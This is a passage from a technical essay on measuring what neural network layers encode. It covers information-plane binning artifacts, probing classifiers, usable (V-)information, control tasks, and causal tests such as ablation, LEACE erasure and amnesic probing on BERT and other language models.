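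Goldfeld and colleagues showed why better estimates could not settle the matter. In the original tanh network, the true value of I(X;R) is 12 bits in every layer at essentially every moment of training, because the network keeps all 4,096 inputs distinct. The falling curves therefore did not reflect a fall in mutual information. When they made the bins narrower, the curves flattened towards 12 bits.

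### How bin width changes the figure

One of their examples is small enough to calculate by hand. A single tanh unit receives one of four equally common inputs, −3, −1, 1 or 3, and has to separate the 3 from the others. During training its weight w grows, while its bias stays near −2.3w, so its activation is roughly tanh(w(x − 2.3)). The four activations at three stages are:

- w = 0.3: −0.920, −0.757, −0.371 and 0.207
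- w = 1: −0.99995, −0.997, −0.862 and 0.604
- w = 2: −0.999999999, −0.999996, −0.989 and 0.885

An observer sorts the activations for four equally likely inputs into bins between −1 and 1 and calculates the information from the bins. If each activation falls in its own bin, the result is 2 bits. If only two share a bin, it is 1.5 bits, and if three do, it is 0.81 bits.

| Bin width | w = 0.3 | w = 1 | w = 2 |
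|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.81 |
| 0.001 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| No binning | 2 | 2 | 2 |

With bins 0.1 wide, the unit seems to lose more than half its information during training. With bins 1 wide, the measured information doesn't change, and with bins 0.001 wide, the apparent loss begins only after w = 1. The unit and its training are the same in every row, so the differences come entirely from the observer's choice of bin width.

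As w grows, the three activations that belong to the same class move closer together, and the binned figures respond to this change. Goldfeld and colleagues call it clustering and conclude that the earlier experiments had been measuring it. Clustering could well matter to the downstream network, since it makes the classes easier to separate. But a measure of clustering describes how the activations are arranged, and its value in bits depends on an arbitrary choice of scale.

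Lorenzen and colleagues found the same sensitivity when they repeated both sides' experiments with 30, 100 and 256 bins. More bins gave higher information estimates in every layer. With 30 bins, the estimates for the ReLU network violated the data processing inequality, because the estimated information about the class was higher in some later layers than in earlier ones.

### Noise and finite precision

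Adding random noise to each activation makes I(X;R) finite and allows it to change during training, because two inputs whose activations are close together become hard to tell apart. Brains already have this kind of noise. Goldfeld and colleagues added random noise to every hidden unit of an artificial network, during both training and use, and built an estimator of I(X;R) with proven error bounds. They found compression in the noisy version of the original tanh network, and it followed the clustering of the activations.

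Unlike a bin width, this noise also affects the downstream network, which can't rely on details that the noise destroys. A digit classifier made about 50 errors on the test images both without noise and at a noise level of 0.05, but 86 at a level of 0.2. Researchers still have to choose the level, and their choice can affect the result. In the four-input example, information rises and then falls when the noise is low, but only rises when the noise is high, because the three activations of the same class are then indistinguishable from the start. The results also apply to noisy networks, while most networks in use run without noise.

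A second defence relies on the finite precision of computers. When w is 4 in the four-input example, the two lowest activations differ by about 7 × 10⁻¹². A standard 32-bit number can't represent so small a difference near −1, so the computer stores both as −1. The unit has then lost half a bit, which no later layer can recover from that unit.

Lorenzen and colleagues built on this idea by training networks whose activations could each take at most 256 values, which is 8-bit precision. They acknowledge that this might look like binning in another place, but the network itself runs on the rounded values, so a calculation from those values includes everything the later layers receive. On the 4,096-input task, they observed compression in the output layer of both the tanh and the ReLU networks, but the only hidden layer that showed it was the last one in the tanh network. Each side was therefore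 partly right, because the compression phase was not just an artifact of binning, but it isn't general either.

The exact figures also became uninformative as networks got larger. On handwritten digits, Lorenzen and colleagues found changes worth analysing only when the network included a layer of two units, which limited accuracy to about 90%. Networks without such a narrow layer exceeded 95% accuracy, but almost every layer held the maximum information throughout training, even at 8-bit precision.

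Large language models seem to behave in the same way. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) calculated how coarsely states can be rounded before different texts might collide. If the closest two states are a distance m apart and each consists of d numbers, rounding to steps smaller than m/√d is guaranteed to keep all the states distinct. A state in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers, and Nikolaou and colleagues measured a smallest distance of 0.620 in its last layer, so any step below about 0.01 is safe. When von Strauss rounded the activations of Llama 3 and Qwen models, 8-bit precision caused no collisions in a large sample of texts, and 4-bit precision caused a modest number, mostly in deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions at 4 bits, but they rounded the weights, not the activations. At the precisions tested, a language model's information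 about its input is finite and well defined, but at or very near its maximum.

### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, add a statistical objection. Information estimated from N inputs can't exceed log₂ N bits. If a layer can take on far more patterns than there are inputs in the sample, and uses many of them, nearly every input produces a different pattern, and the estimate stays close to that limit even when the true value is much higher. A layer that uses only a few patterns needs fewer inputs, but researchers don't know in advance whether it does. Nothnagel and Geiger calculate that an eight-unit layer with 8-bit activations would need about 10³⁵ inputs for a reliable estimate, and they regard the earlier figures for such networks as unreliable. This is a serious problem for Lorenzen and colleagues' work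 on handwritten digits, but it doesn't seem to affect their main experiment, which used all 4,096 possible inputs and so needed no estimate from a sample.

To stay within safe limits, Nothnagel and Geiger trained 375 networks whose hidden units could only be on or off, and mainly analysed layers of ten units or fewer. In most of their experiments, the information in a layer ended at least 25% below its peak. One digit classifier reached 96.8% accuracy, and its last hidden layer ended with slightly more than log₂ 10 (about 3.3) bits, which suggests that the layer had nearly collapsed to one pattern per digit.

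But compression did not reliably predict accuracy on new inputs. Across designs and data sets, the rank correlation between a layer's final information and that accuracy ranged from −0.76 to 0.86. If compression helped in general, the correlations would be consistently negative. Nothnagel and Geiger suggest that a layer's information can shrink either because the layer discards irrelevant detail or because it loses what the task needs, though they add that even their small networks don't fully fit this explanation. In earlier work by Goldfeld and colleagues, a network that didn't compress generalised better than one that did.

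So compression happens in some networks, but the evidence doesn't show that it explains generalisation. Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) responded in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* by replacing I(X;R) with a measure that is always finite and is based on synergy between parts of the input. They report compression with five activation functions, including ReLU, where the standard measure showed it only with tanh. However, they still estimate information by binning, arguing that they need only relative trends, and the four-input example shows that trends can also depend on bin width. Their measure also concerns how input features combine to produce the output, so it gives one result for the whole network and doesn't measure what any particular hidden layer holds.

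*Learning is Forgetting* (2026) still treats the training of language models as lossy compression, even though Nikolaou and colleagues proved that the models' last states lose no information about the input. Both can be right only if the compression refers to something coarser than the exact activations.

Instead of using Shannon's measure, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, measure how well a simple decoder can reconstruct a layer's input from its output. They trained linear decoders on small patches of the data passing through nine image networks. Among layers whose filters span more than one position, the decoders accounted for almost all the variation in the first layer's input but only 10 to 40% in the last layer's, in seven of the nine networks. This figure is finite and differs between trained and random weights,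 so it is more informative than a constant. It also depends on the decoder: where a layer had fewer outputs than its input required, larger decoders recovered more. Spiridonov and colleagues therefore describe it as close to usable information, which measures what a specified kind of decoder can extract.

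## How much can an observer with a limited readout extract?

An observer with a copy of GPT-2's weights can recover a short text from its hidden states, but may have to rerun the network thousands of times for each token. Most observers use a far simpler readout, such as a weighted sum of the activations. How much they can extract depends on how the layer encodes the information as well as how much it contains. They usually measure this by training a probe.

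### How to train a probe

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews the method and its weaknesses. The procedure has five steps:

1. Take a trained network and freeze it, so that its weights no longer change.
2. Run it on a set of inputs and record the activations of the chosen layer.
3. Label each input with the value of the condition, for example the part of speech of a word.
4. Train a separate classifier, the probe, to predict the label from the recorded activations.
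5. Test the probe on held-out data, meaning inputs that played no part in its training.

The last step matters because a probe with enough weights can memorise its training examples. It could learn to reproduce a list of coin tosses, but it would be right only half the time on new tosses.

A probe is usually scored by its accuracy, but Belinkov points out that a figure such as 87.8% is hard to interpret by itself. Researchers may compare it with the accuracy of always guessing the most common label, or with the same probe's accuracy on a network with random weights, which can be surprisingly high. For an upper benchmark, some train a whole network to predict the condition directly from the input.

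### From a probe's predictions to bits

Most probes give a probability q(s|r) to each value s of the condition after seeing a response r. The cross-entropy averages how badly these probabilities fit the true values:

H_q(S|R) = E[log₂(1/q(s|r))].

The loss on one input is small if the probe gave the true value a high probability, and large if it gave it a low one. Pimentel and colleagues split the average into two parts:

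H_q(S|R) = H(S|R) + E[KL(p(·|r) ‖ q(·|r))].

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones, and it is never negative. The cross-entropy therefore can't be lower than the uncertainty that really remains, which means that

I(S;R) ≥ H(S) − H_q(S|R).

Every probe gives a lower bound on the mutual information, apart from sampling error in the held-out data, but the bound can be very loose. The unit in the earlier example matches a two-valued condition 80% of the time, and so carries 0.28 bits about it. A probe that copies the unit and assigns its guess a probability of 80% recovers all 0.28 bits. If it instead assigns a probability of 95%, the bound drops to 0.08 bits, and at 99% it is −0.34 bits. All of these probes are right 80% of the time, because accuracy doesn't depend on how confident the probe is in its guess.

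### Usable information

The bound treats any shortfall in the probe as measurement error. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, made the limits of the observer part of the definition instead. Let V be the family of readouts that the observer can use, such as all linear classifiers. The uncertainty that remains for this observer is

H_V(S|R) = inf_{f∈V} E[log₂(1/f[r](s))],

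where f[r](s) is the probability that readout f gives to s after seeing r, and "inf" is the lowest loss that readouts in V can reach or approach. H_V(S|∅) is the lowest loss they can reach without seeing the response at all. Usable information, or V-information, is the difference:

I_V(R→S) = H_V(S|∅) − H_V(S|R).

The definition requires that a readout in V can always ignore the response, so V-information is never negative. If V contains every possible readout, V-information equals mutual information. If V contains only linear predictions with Gaussian errors of a fixed size, V-information reduces to the variance that a linear regression explains. Unlike mutual information, V-information depends on which variable is predicted from the other, since a code may be easy to compute from a message even when the message is practically impossible to compute from the code.

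Processing can also increase usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message whose public key is known. With unlimited computation, anyone could work out the plain text from the encrypted text or the reverse, so both carry the same mutual information about the message's topic. A reader who can't break the code gets almost no usable information from the encrypted text, but decrypting it makes that information usable. The data processing inequality doesn't apply because it assumes that the observer could do the processing as part of the readout. If t is the decryption and f is a readout in V, the combined readout f(t(r)) may lie outside V.

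V-information is also easier to estimate. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the estimation error, which typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples and is tighter for simpler families. An observer who has to learn about each pattern of activations separately needs the huge samples that Nothnagel and Geiger calculated for small layers, but a linear readout of a two-valued condition requires learning only one weight per unit.

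### What different probes extract from the five-unit layer

The five-unit layer holds 1 bit about colour, in h2, and 1 bit about motion, which is h3 XOR h4. A logistic probe computes a score z, a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, and turns it into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The probe needs only a large weight on h2 to read colour. Its loss approaches zero as that weight grows, so the usable information about colour is 1 bit.

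For motion it is 0 bits. Write z(h3, h4) for the score in each of the four equally common cases. Whatever the weights,

z(0,1) + z(1,0) = z(0,0) + z(1,1).

The two sums are always equal, so a probe can't raise the scores on the left, where motion is 1, without raising those on the right, where motion is 0, by the same total. A confident error adds more to the cross-entropy than an equally confident correct answer removes, so the best logistic probe gives every case a score of 0, or a probability of 50%. Its loss is the full 1 bit. The other units can't reduce this loss because they are independent of texture and motion.

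An observer who looked only at accuracy would reach a different conclusion. The score z = 2h3 + 2h4 − 1 is −1 when both units are 0, 1 when exactly one is 1, and 3 when both are 1. With a threshold at zero, the probe classifies three of the four cases correctly, so its accuracy is 75%, compared with 50% for guessing. Its one error, when both units are 1, is its most confident prediction. This raises the average loss to 1.44 bits, which is worse than the 1 bit from assigning every case a probability of 50%.

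The observer could also keep only the threshold's yes-or-no answer and count how often each answer is right. "No" is always right and "yes" is right two times in three, which gives 0.31 bits. The result depends on how the readout turns a score into a probability, so calling V "linear" does not fully describe it.

A probe with one hidden layer can compute XOR exactly. With ReLU units, the expression

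ReLU(h3 + h4) − 2 ReLU(h3 + h4 − 1)

is 1 when the two units differ and 0 when they match.

| Family of readouts | Bits about colour | Bits about motion | Best accuracy on motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1 | 0 | 75% |
| Threshold, then a probability for each answer | 1 | 0.31 | 75% |
| One hidden layer | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1 | 100% |

Network B computes this XOR, so one of its later units equals motion. A logistic probe on that later layer extracts the full bit. From the earlier layer to the later one, the mutual information stays at 1 bit while the linearly usable information rises from 0 to 1 bit.

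### How powerful should a probe be?

Many researchers prefer simple probes because a powerful one might itself learn to compute the condition. If a layer preserves the whole input, a large enough probe trained on enough examples could predict almost any condition that the input determines. Hewitt and Liang (2019) therefore asked, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, whether high accuracy means that a representation encodes linguistic structure or only that the probe has learned the task.

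Pimentel and colleagues replied that this is a false choice. A probe can learn to predict the condition from the activations only if the activations carry information about it. They recommended estimating mutual information with the best-performing probe available, however complex, because it gives the tightest bound. For each estimate, they trained 50 probes and kept the best.

This is correct for mutual information, but that quantity is already known for any layer that keeps all inputs distinct, so results on all such layers should approach the same value as probes improve. Pimentel and colleagues accept this and write that a perfect probe would teach us about the language and not about the representation. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, concluded instead that estimating mutual information is not the purpose of probing. They regard V as a hypothesis about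 how the layer encodes the condition. A linear probe tests whether a weighted sum is enough, and a deeper probe's higher score does not correct that result, because the deeper probe tests a different hypothesis. This interpretation seems better because it explains why anyone would probe a layer whose mutual information they already know.

It still leaves the observer to choose V. "Linear" is fairly precise, but "simple" is not, because a probe with a single hidden layer can represent practically any function if that layer is large enough, as Pimentel and colleagues point out. Training also adds some uncertainty, since Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *DIRECTPROBE*, found that the same classifier's accuracy could vary by about 8% between training runs on a task about the meanings of prepositions.

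Zhou and Srikumar's alternative to training a probe merges nearby examples with the same label into groups, as long as a flat boundary can still separate each group from those with other labels. If there are as many groups as labels, a linear classifier can fit the data. With 17 parts of speech as labels, the method produced 17 groups for four of the five language models they tested and 1,487 for the fifth, RoBERTa-large. But a linear classifier fitted 99.97% of RoBERTa-large's training examples, so the number of groups can make a layer look far less linear than it is in practice.

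### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang's solution was to measure how well a probe can learn labels that have no linguistic meaning. In their control task, each word in the vocabulary is assigned a random part of speech, which stays the same in every sentence. A probe can succeed only by identifying the word and memorising its label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

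They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model that, like BERT, represents each word in its context. The training set had almost 40,000 sentences and 45 parts of speech.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

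The large probe scored 0.1 points higher on the real task but was more than 20 points better at memorising. Reducing the probe's hidden layer to 10 units restored much of the selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, a popular way to restrain probes by randomly switching off some of their units during training, did not reliably help. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the most accurate probe still had two hidden layers after Hewitt and Liang tuned every probe for selectivity. It scored 92.8%, compared with 91.0% for a probe with no hidden layers. They concluded that some information about sentence structure was not available to the simpler probe.

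Pimentel and colleagues raised two objections to the control task. The first is that it hardly resembles language, because a lookup table with no trained weights would solve it as well as possible. The second is that it penalises memorisation, which is part of knowing a language because speakers have to learn words individually.

Hewitt and Liang's figures suggest that selectivity depends on the layer as well as the probe. They wrote that only the probe itself can learn the control task, but their linear probe's accuracy on that task was 71.2% on ELMo's first layer, 65.2% on the second and 75.7% when the layers above the word representations had random weights. The same kind of probe scores higher when it can identify the word more easily from the activations. Hewitt and Liang used this to explain why the second layer had lower accuracy than the first on the linguistic task but higher selectivity.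 *Probing via Prompting* (2022) also questions whether control accuracy depends on the probe alone. Its method, which uses a prompt to draw the labels from the language model itself, scored 74.48% on random labels. That made it the least selective method tested by the usual standard, but the paper's other comparisons pointed to the opposite conclusion.

Selectivity is best understood as how much more easily a probe learns the real labels than arbitrary labels with the same structure. The arbitrary labels should preserve whatever shortcut the observer worries the probe is using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies this idea to two language models, using probes that predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning succeed when researchers copy them into another run. States from earlier in the reasoning succeed more often,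 so a probe might score well just by recognising the position. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 main probes score higher than this control, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

### Counting the effort of learning

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, combine a probe's performance and the effort of training it into a single number. Suppose Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob every label in as few bits as possible. If they already shared a trained probe, she would need about as many bits as its total cross-entropy. Since they don't, she must also send enough information for Bob to obtain the probe.

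One way to do this is to build up the probe along the way. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels uncompressed, at log₂ K bits each for K possible labels. She and Bob then train identical probes on those labels, and she uses the probe's predictions to compress the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has the whole data set. The total is

L = t₁ log₂ K + Σᵢ log₂(1/pᵢ(block i+1)),

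where t₁ is the size of the first block and pᵢ is the probability that the probe trained on the first i blocks gives to the labels in the next one. If the layer makes the condition easy to learn, compression starts early and the message is short. Voita and Titov also tried sending the probe's weights explicitly, and the two methods gave similar results.

On ELMo's word layer, which ignores context, a large probe scored 93.7% on real parts of speech and 96.3% on random ones. Judged by accuracy, the layer seems to encode the random labels better, but the description length was shorter for the real labels, at 173 kilobits against 302. One layer up, the lengths were 96 and 515 kilobits, or about 0.10 and 0.54 bits per word. Across ten probe designs on the word layer, accuracy was higher for the random labels in eight, while description length was shorter for the real labels in all ten. Description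 length also separated trained networks from random ones more clearly than accuracy did. In another set of tests, accuracies of 97.8% and 95.7% corresponded to description lengths of 192 and 294 kilobits.

Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, note that description length grows without limit as the observer adds examples, so it is only useful for comparing results on the same data. Dividing by the number of labels removes this growth. If training always finds the best probe in a family V, the length per label approaches H_V(S|R) as the data set grows, because the extra length from learning the probe is spread over more labels.

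Pimentel and Cotterell prefer to plot information against the number of examples. Their Bayesian mutual information is

I_θ(R→S | d_N) = H_θ(S | d_N) − H_θ(S | R, d_N),

where both terms are the cross-entropy of an agent that has updated its beliefs on N examples, d_N. In the first term the agent predicts without the activations, and in the second it has them. Probes normally start at zero, since an untrained one gains nothing from the activations. With unlimited data, the measure converges on V-information, or on mutual information if the family contains the true probabilities.

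The information can also be negative. Suppose an agent believes that two unrelated fair coins match two times out of three. Seeing one coin raises its average loss in predicting the other from 1 bit to 1.085, so the information is −0.085 bits. Pimentel and Cotterell found the same effect in experiments on predicting grammatical relations in English. With very few examples, using representations from BERT and two similar models gave worse predictions than using no representation, probably because the probes overfitted. The simpler fastText representations helped even with very few examples. With more data, ALBERT, one of the two models similar to BERT, gave the most information. A ranking of representations can therefore depend on how many labelled examples the observer has. In these experiments, though, the agent was an ordinary probe with a penalty on large weights, because exact Bayesian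 updating was not feasible.

### What a layer adds to a baseline

To measure what a hidden layer adds to a simpler baseline, such as the identity of the word, observers usually probe both and subtract the baseline's score from the layer's. Hewitt and colleagues point out that this method can miss information the layer adds. For example, a representation might encode a word's part of speech only where the word itself leaves it open, as with "love", which can be a noun or a verb. Most words are not ambiguous, so a probe of this representation would score worse than a probe of the word alone, and an observer would wrongly conclude that the representation adds nothing.

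Their alternative, conditional probing, gives the baseline B to both probes and the layer to only one:

I_V(R→S | B) = H_V(S|B) − H_V(S|B, R).

The five-unit layer shows the difference when h3 is the baseline, h4 is the representation, motion is the condition and the probe has one hidden layer. h3 and h4 each give 0 bits of usable information alone, so subtracting one result from the other gives 0. Conditional probing detects that adding h4 to h3 raises the usable information from 0 to 1 bit.

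Hewitt and colleagues tested linear probes on ELMo, with the word layer as the baseline. Subtracting the baseline's result from each contextual layer's result gave 0.20 bits of additional information about part of speech for the first contextual layer and 0.16 for the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. Much of the apparent decline between the layers was therefore a loss of information that the word layer already supplied. In RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, part-of-speech information unavailable from the word layer also persisted into deeper layers than subtraction had suggested. For named entities and sentiment, conditioning on the word layer did not change the pattern.

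### Why linear probes work so often

Linear probes do surprisingly well on transformers, given how much nonlinear processing these networks do. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, attribute this to how transformers pass information along. Each position in the text has a residual stream, a running list of numbers to which every layer adds its result. Attention moves information from one position's stream to another's through a linear map, and another linear map turns the stream's final state into a score for each possible next token.

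A linear map that reads a single number from a state h computes w·h for some fixed weights w. Its output depends only on the part of h along w, so whatever it reads must lie along the same direction in every context. Saurez and colleagues proved this more generally for any feature decoded through a linear interface. They also found that the name of a country gives a usable direction. In 91.5% of the attention heads they tested in Llama 3 8B, prompts such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower" were more similar to the name of the right country than to the names of others.

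The theorem assumes, however, that the network decodes the feature linearly. It explains why a linear probe would find such a feature but doesn't show how many features are decoded linearly. Transformer layers also contain nonlinear stages, which can combine several directions at once, as network B does with h3 and h4.

Saurez and colleagues' own experiment shows how much depends on this assumption. They trained a small transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, with a nonlinear output stage in place of the usual linear one. The network reached about 95% accuracy, but a linear probe on the same hidden states reached only about 20%. In other training runs, the network happened to arrange the numbers in a circle, a common solution to this kind of problem, and the linear probe also succeeded. So a network can rely on information that a linear probe mostly misses, although this small network was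 built to make that possible.

### Can a linear probe stand in for the downstream network?

The case for a linear probe is strongest at the last hidden layer of a language model, because the network's own output stage is also linear. The linearly usable information at that layer is roughly what a linear output stage could extract if someone retrained it to predict the condition. But the actual output stage has fixed weights that were trained to predict the next token, and it may be insensitive to the direction the probe found.

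At an earlier layer, the rest of the network is more powerful than a linear probe because it has many nonlinear layers and can combine information from different positions. A probe with a hidden layer may be closer in power, but its weights still come from training on the observer's labels. Belinkov describes this disconnect between the probe and the original network as a main limitation of the method. Still, how easily a property can be extracted may be a clue to whether the network uses it. Belinkov cites a 2021 study by Lovering and colleagues in which models' predictions tended to agree with a property when its description length was short, though other studies report mismatches.

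An observer can also build V from the downstream network. In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026), each readout is a small trainable adapter that translates one network's activations, followed by the fixed output stages of another network. Researchers had already used this arrangement, called stitching, to compare networks. Almudévar and Ortega prove that training the adapter amounts to estimating a conditional form of usable information. They also show that two layers can look different to an observer with a restricted adapter but equivalent to one with a more flexible adapter.

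This comes closer to what a real downstream network could extract, but only for the task that its output stages perform. Network A's output stage reports shape, so an observer can't use it to measure information about colour without retraining it. The comparison also concerns what the layers make available, so the five-unit layers of networks A and B count as equivalent for every possible task, even though the networks use different conditions.

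A logistic probe wrongly suggests that network B uses colour and not motion. It extracts 1 bit about colour, which the network ignores, and 0 bits about motion, which the output depends on. A probe with a hidden layer would also find motion, but it would still find colour and so wrongly suggest that the network uses it.

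## How can one test whether the network uses the information?

A probe measures an association between a condition and a layer's activations. A network uses its information about the condition if changing or removing that information would change the output. This is a causal relationship, so recording activations cannot show whether the network uses the information, as the example of networks A and B showed.

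The most direct test is to change the condition in the input and see whether the output changes. This is easy for the objects in the five-unit example, whose properties vary independently, but much harder for sentences, because changing a word's part of speech usually means changing the word. Changing the input also doesn't show where in the network the information matters. Researchers therefore often intervene on the hidden layer itself.

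### Deleting units

Deletion removes a unit's normal contribution by replacing its activation, usually with zero, the unit's average activation, or its activation on an unrelated input (known as resampling).

If we hold h1 at zero in network A, the output is 0 for every object, so the output depends on h1. But this doesn't show which condition matters. For example, deleting h3 disrupts network B even though network B doesn't use texture.

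A null result can mislead as well. Suppose that a network C has the same five units but also connects h5 to the output, which is now h1 OR h5 (1 when either unit is 1). Both units equal the object's shape, so the output does too. Setting just one of them to zero changes no outputs, because the other still supplies the shape, even though shape is the only condition the network uses. Setting both to zero makes every output 0. Resampling h1 alone would also show an effect, since the output changes in the quarter of cases where h5 is 0 and the replacement is 1.

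Deleting units in groups would reveal backups of this kind, but five units already form 31 groups, and each further unit roughly doubles the number. Neuroscientists face the same problem. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on mice planning a movement, in which neurons on both sides of the brain predicted what the animal would do. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity was displaced but soon recovered, whereas when they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the waiting period ended. Either side could maintain the plan and restore the other, so silencing only one would have made that side look unimportant.

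### Erasing a condition

Erasure targets the condition instead of particular units. One method is iterative nullspace projection, which Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues used in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). The researcher trains a linear classifier to predict the condition, takes the direction w that it relies on, and removes that direction from every response r:

r′ = r − (w·r / w·w) w.

A new classifier may still find the condition in what remains, so the researcher trains one, removes its direction too, and repeats this until no classifier does noticeably better than always guessing the most common value.

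*LEACE* (2023) replaces these rounds with a single formula. It relies on a theorem that linear readouts of a layer can't beat a constant guess, as measured by cross-entropy or any other convex loss, exactly when the layer's average activations are the same for every value of the condition. Equal averages are enough because, with a convex loss, a readout's average loss on the inputs that share a value is at least the loss it would have at their average score. A linear readout's average score depends only on the average activations, so if those are equal for all values, the average score is too, and guessing that score for every input does at least as well as the readout.

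Equal averages also mean that no unit has any covariance with the condition. The LEACE formula removes this covariance:

r′ = r − W⁺PW(r − μ).

Here μ is the layer's average activation. W rescales the activations so that they are uncorrelated and vary equally in every direction, P keeps only the directions that covary with the condition, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. Of all the linear edits that achieve the goal, with or without an added constant, this one changes the activations least in mean squared distance.

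When we use LEACE to erase shape from the five-unit layer, h1 and h5 both become 0.5 on every input. Networks A and C then each give the same output for every object. Erasure therefore shows that both networks use shape, though deleting single units did not show this for network C.

In network B, by contrast, the averages of h3 and h4 are 0.5 whether the object moves left or right, so motion has no covariance with either unit. P is therefore zero, and the formula leaves the activations unchanged. The network's output still matches motion perfectly, and a researcher might conclude that the network doesn't use motion. If the researcher then erases texture, h3 becomes 0.5 on every input and h4 stays the same. The output no longer follows motion, because h4 carries no information about motion without h3. Linear erasure therefore suggests two wrong conclusions, that network B uses texture and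 that it doesn't use motion.

The guarantee covers only convex losses, even for linear readouts. A threshold readout can still identify motion with 75% accuracy after LEACE, since LEACE changed nothing. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) similarly notes that a linear score can still be informative about how to rank examples when the averages are equal. *LEACE* conjectures that no tractable edit can protect against every nonlinear readout without damaging the rest of the representation, unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

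### Amnesic probing

Elazar and colleagues used erasure to test whether a network needs the properties that probes find easily. They studied BERT's last hidden layer, from which the output stage predicts a word. They trained linear probes for six grammatical and semantic properties on 100,000 words or word pieces, erased each property by iterative projection, and passed the altered activations to the output stage.

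They also removed the same number of random directions, as a control, to measure how much damage came simply from removing so many directions. In the main experiment, BERT's input included the word it had to predict, and without any intervention its prediction was right about 94% of the time.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Word accuracy after random removal | Word accuracy after erasure |
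|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 93.9% | 94.3% |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that a probe can decode but the network seems not to use. Probes found them far more often than guessing would, but erasing this information slightly improved word prediction. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of erasure was only 0.085. Six properties are too few to show that the two are unrelated in general, but the phrase boundaries show that an accurate probe doesn't guarantee that the network uses the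 information at that layer.

The evidence that BERT uses a property is strongest for the two kinds of part-of-speech label, where erasure harmed the network's predictions much more than random removal did. It is weak for grammatical relations, because random removal alone destroyed most of the network's accuracy. As a further control, Elazar and colleagues gave the erased labels back and retrained the output stage. Accuracy returned to at least 92.7% for every property except grammatical relations, where it reached only 73.8%, so erasing them had also removed much other information.

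They repeated the experiment with the word hidden from BERT, as words are during its training. Erasing the broad part of speech lowered accuracy from 57.0% to 33.3%, while random removal lowered it only to 54.6%. The same erasure lowered accuracy on conjunctions from 78.0% to 4.3%, but on nouns only from 42.9% to 34.3%. BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" in one sentence and "of" with "say" in another. One would expect such errors from a network that has lost information about which kind of word belongs in the gap.

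When a property was erased from one layer, later layers often made it linearly readable again, much as network B does with motion. In tests where BERT could see the word, Elazar and colleagues erased the broad part of speech from each of the first seven layers in turn and trained new probes on the layers above. These probes lost only 5.7 to 12.7 percentage points of accuracy. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) therefore describes such interventions as incomplete.

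The choice of eraser also affects the conclusions. *LEACE* repeated the part-of-speech experiment with 18 labels, for which iterative projection removed 360 dimensions and LEACE only 17. Iterative projection had its largest effect on word prediction at layer 6, while LEACE's effect was mild until layer 8 and peaked at layer 11. Much of the earlier damage probably came from losing hundreds of dimensions rather than from losing the part of speech.

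LEACE changes so little that researchers can apply it at every layer in turn, which gives later layers less chance to recover the erased information. Erasing part of speech this way in LLaMA 7B, a language model, raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random directions had no effect. An earlier erasure method raised the loss to 3.24. In another model, Pythia 6.9B, LEACE raised the loss from 0.64 to 3.57, which is worse than the 2.66 a model could get from token frequencies alone. A network that had lost only part-of-speech information should still reach 2.66 or lower, so some of the damage must have another cause.

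Erasure studies don't show that probes generally find unused information. Belinkov contrasts amnesic probing with a 2018 study by Giulianelli and colleagues, who used a probe that detects whether a subject is singular or plural to adjust a language model's activations. This improved the model's performance on sentences designed to test subject-verb agreement, and they concluded that probes can find features the model uses. Their result is compatible with the erasure results, since a probe may find information that the network uses in one case and not in another.

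### Swapping in activations from another run

Activation patching replaces information instead of removing it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of a model that can correctly complete sentences about where landmarks are. A researcher runs it on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves the activations of one component. The researcher then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", replacing that component's activations with the saved ones. If the model now outputs "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably matters for retrieving the location.

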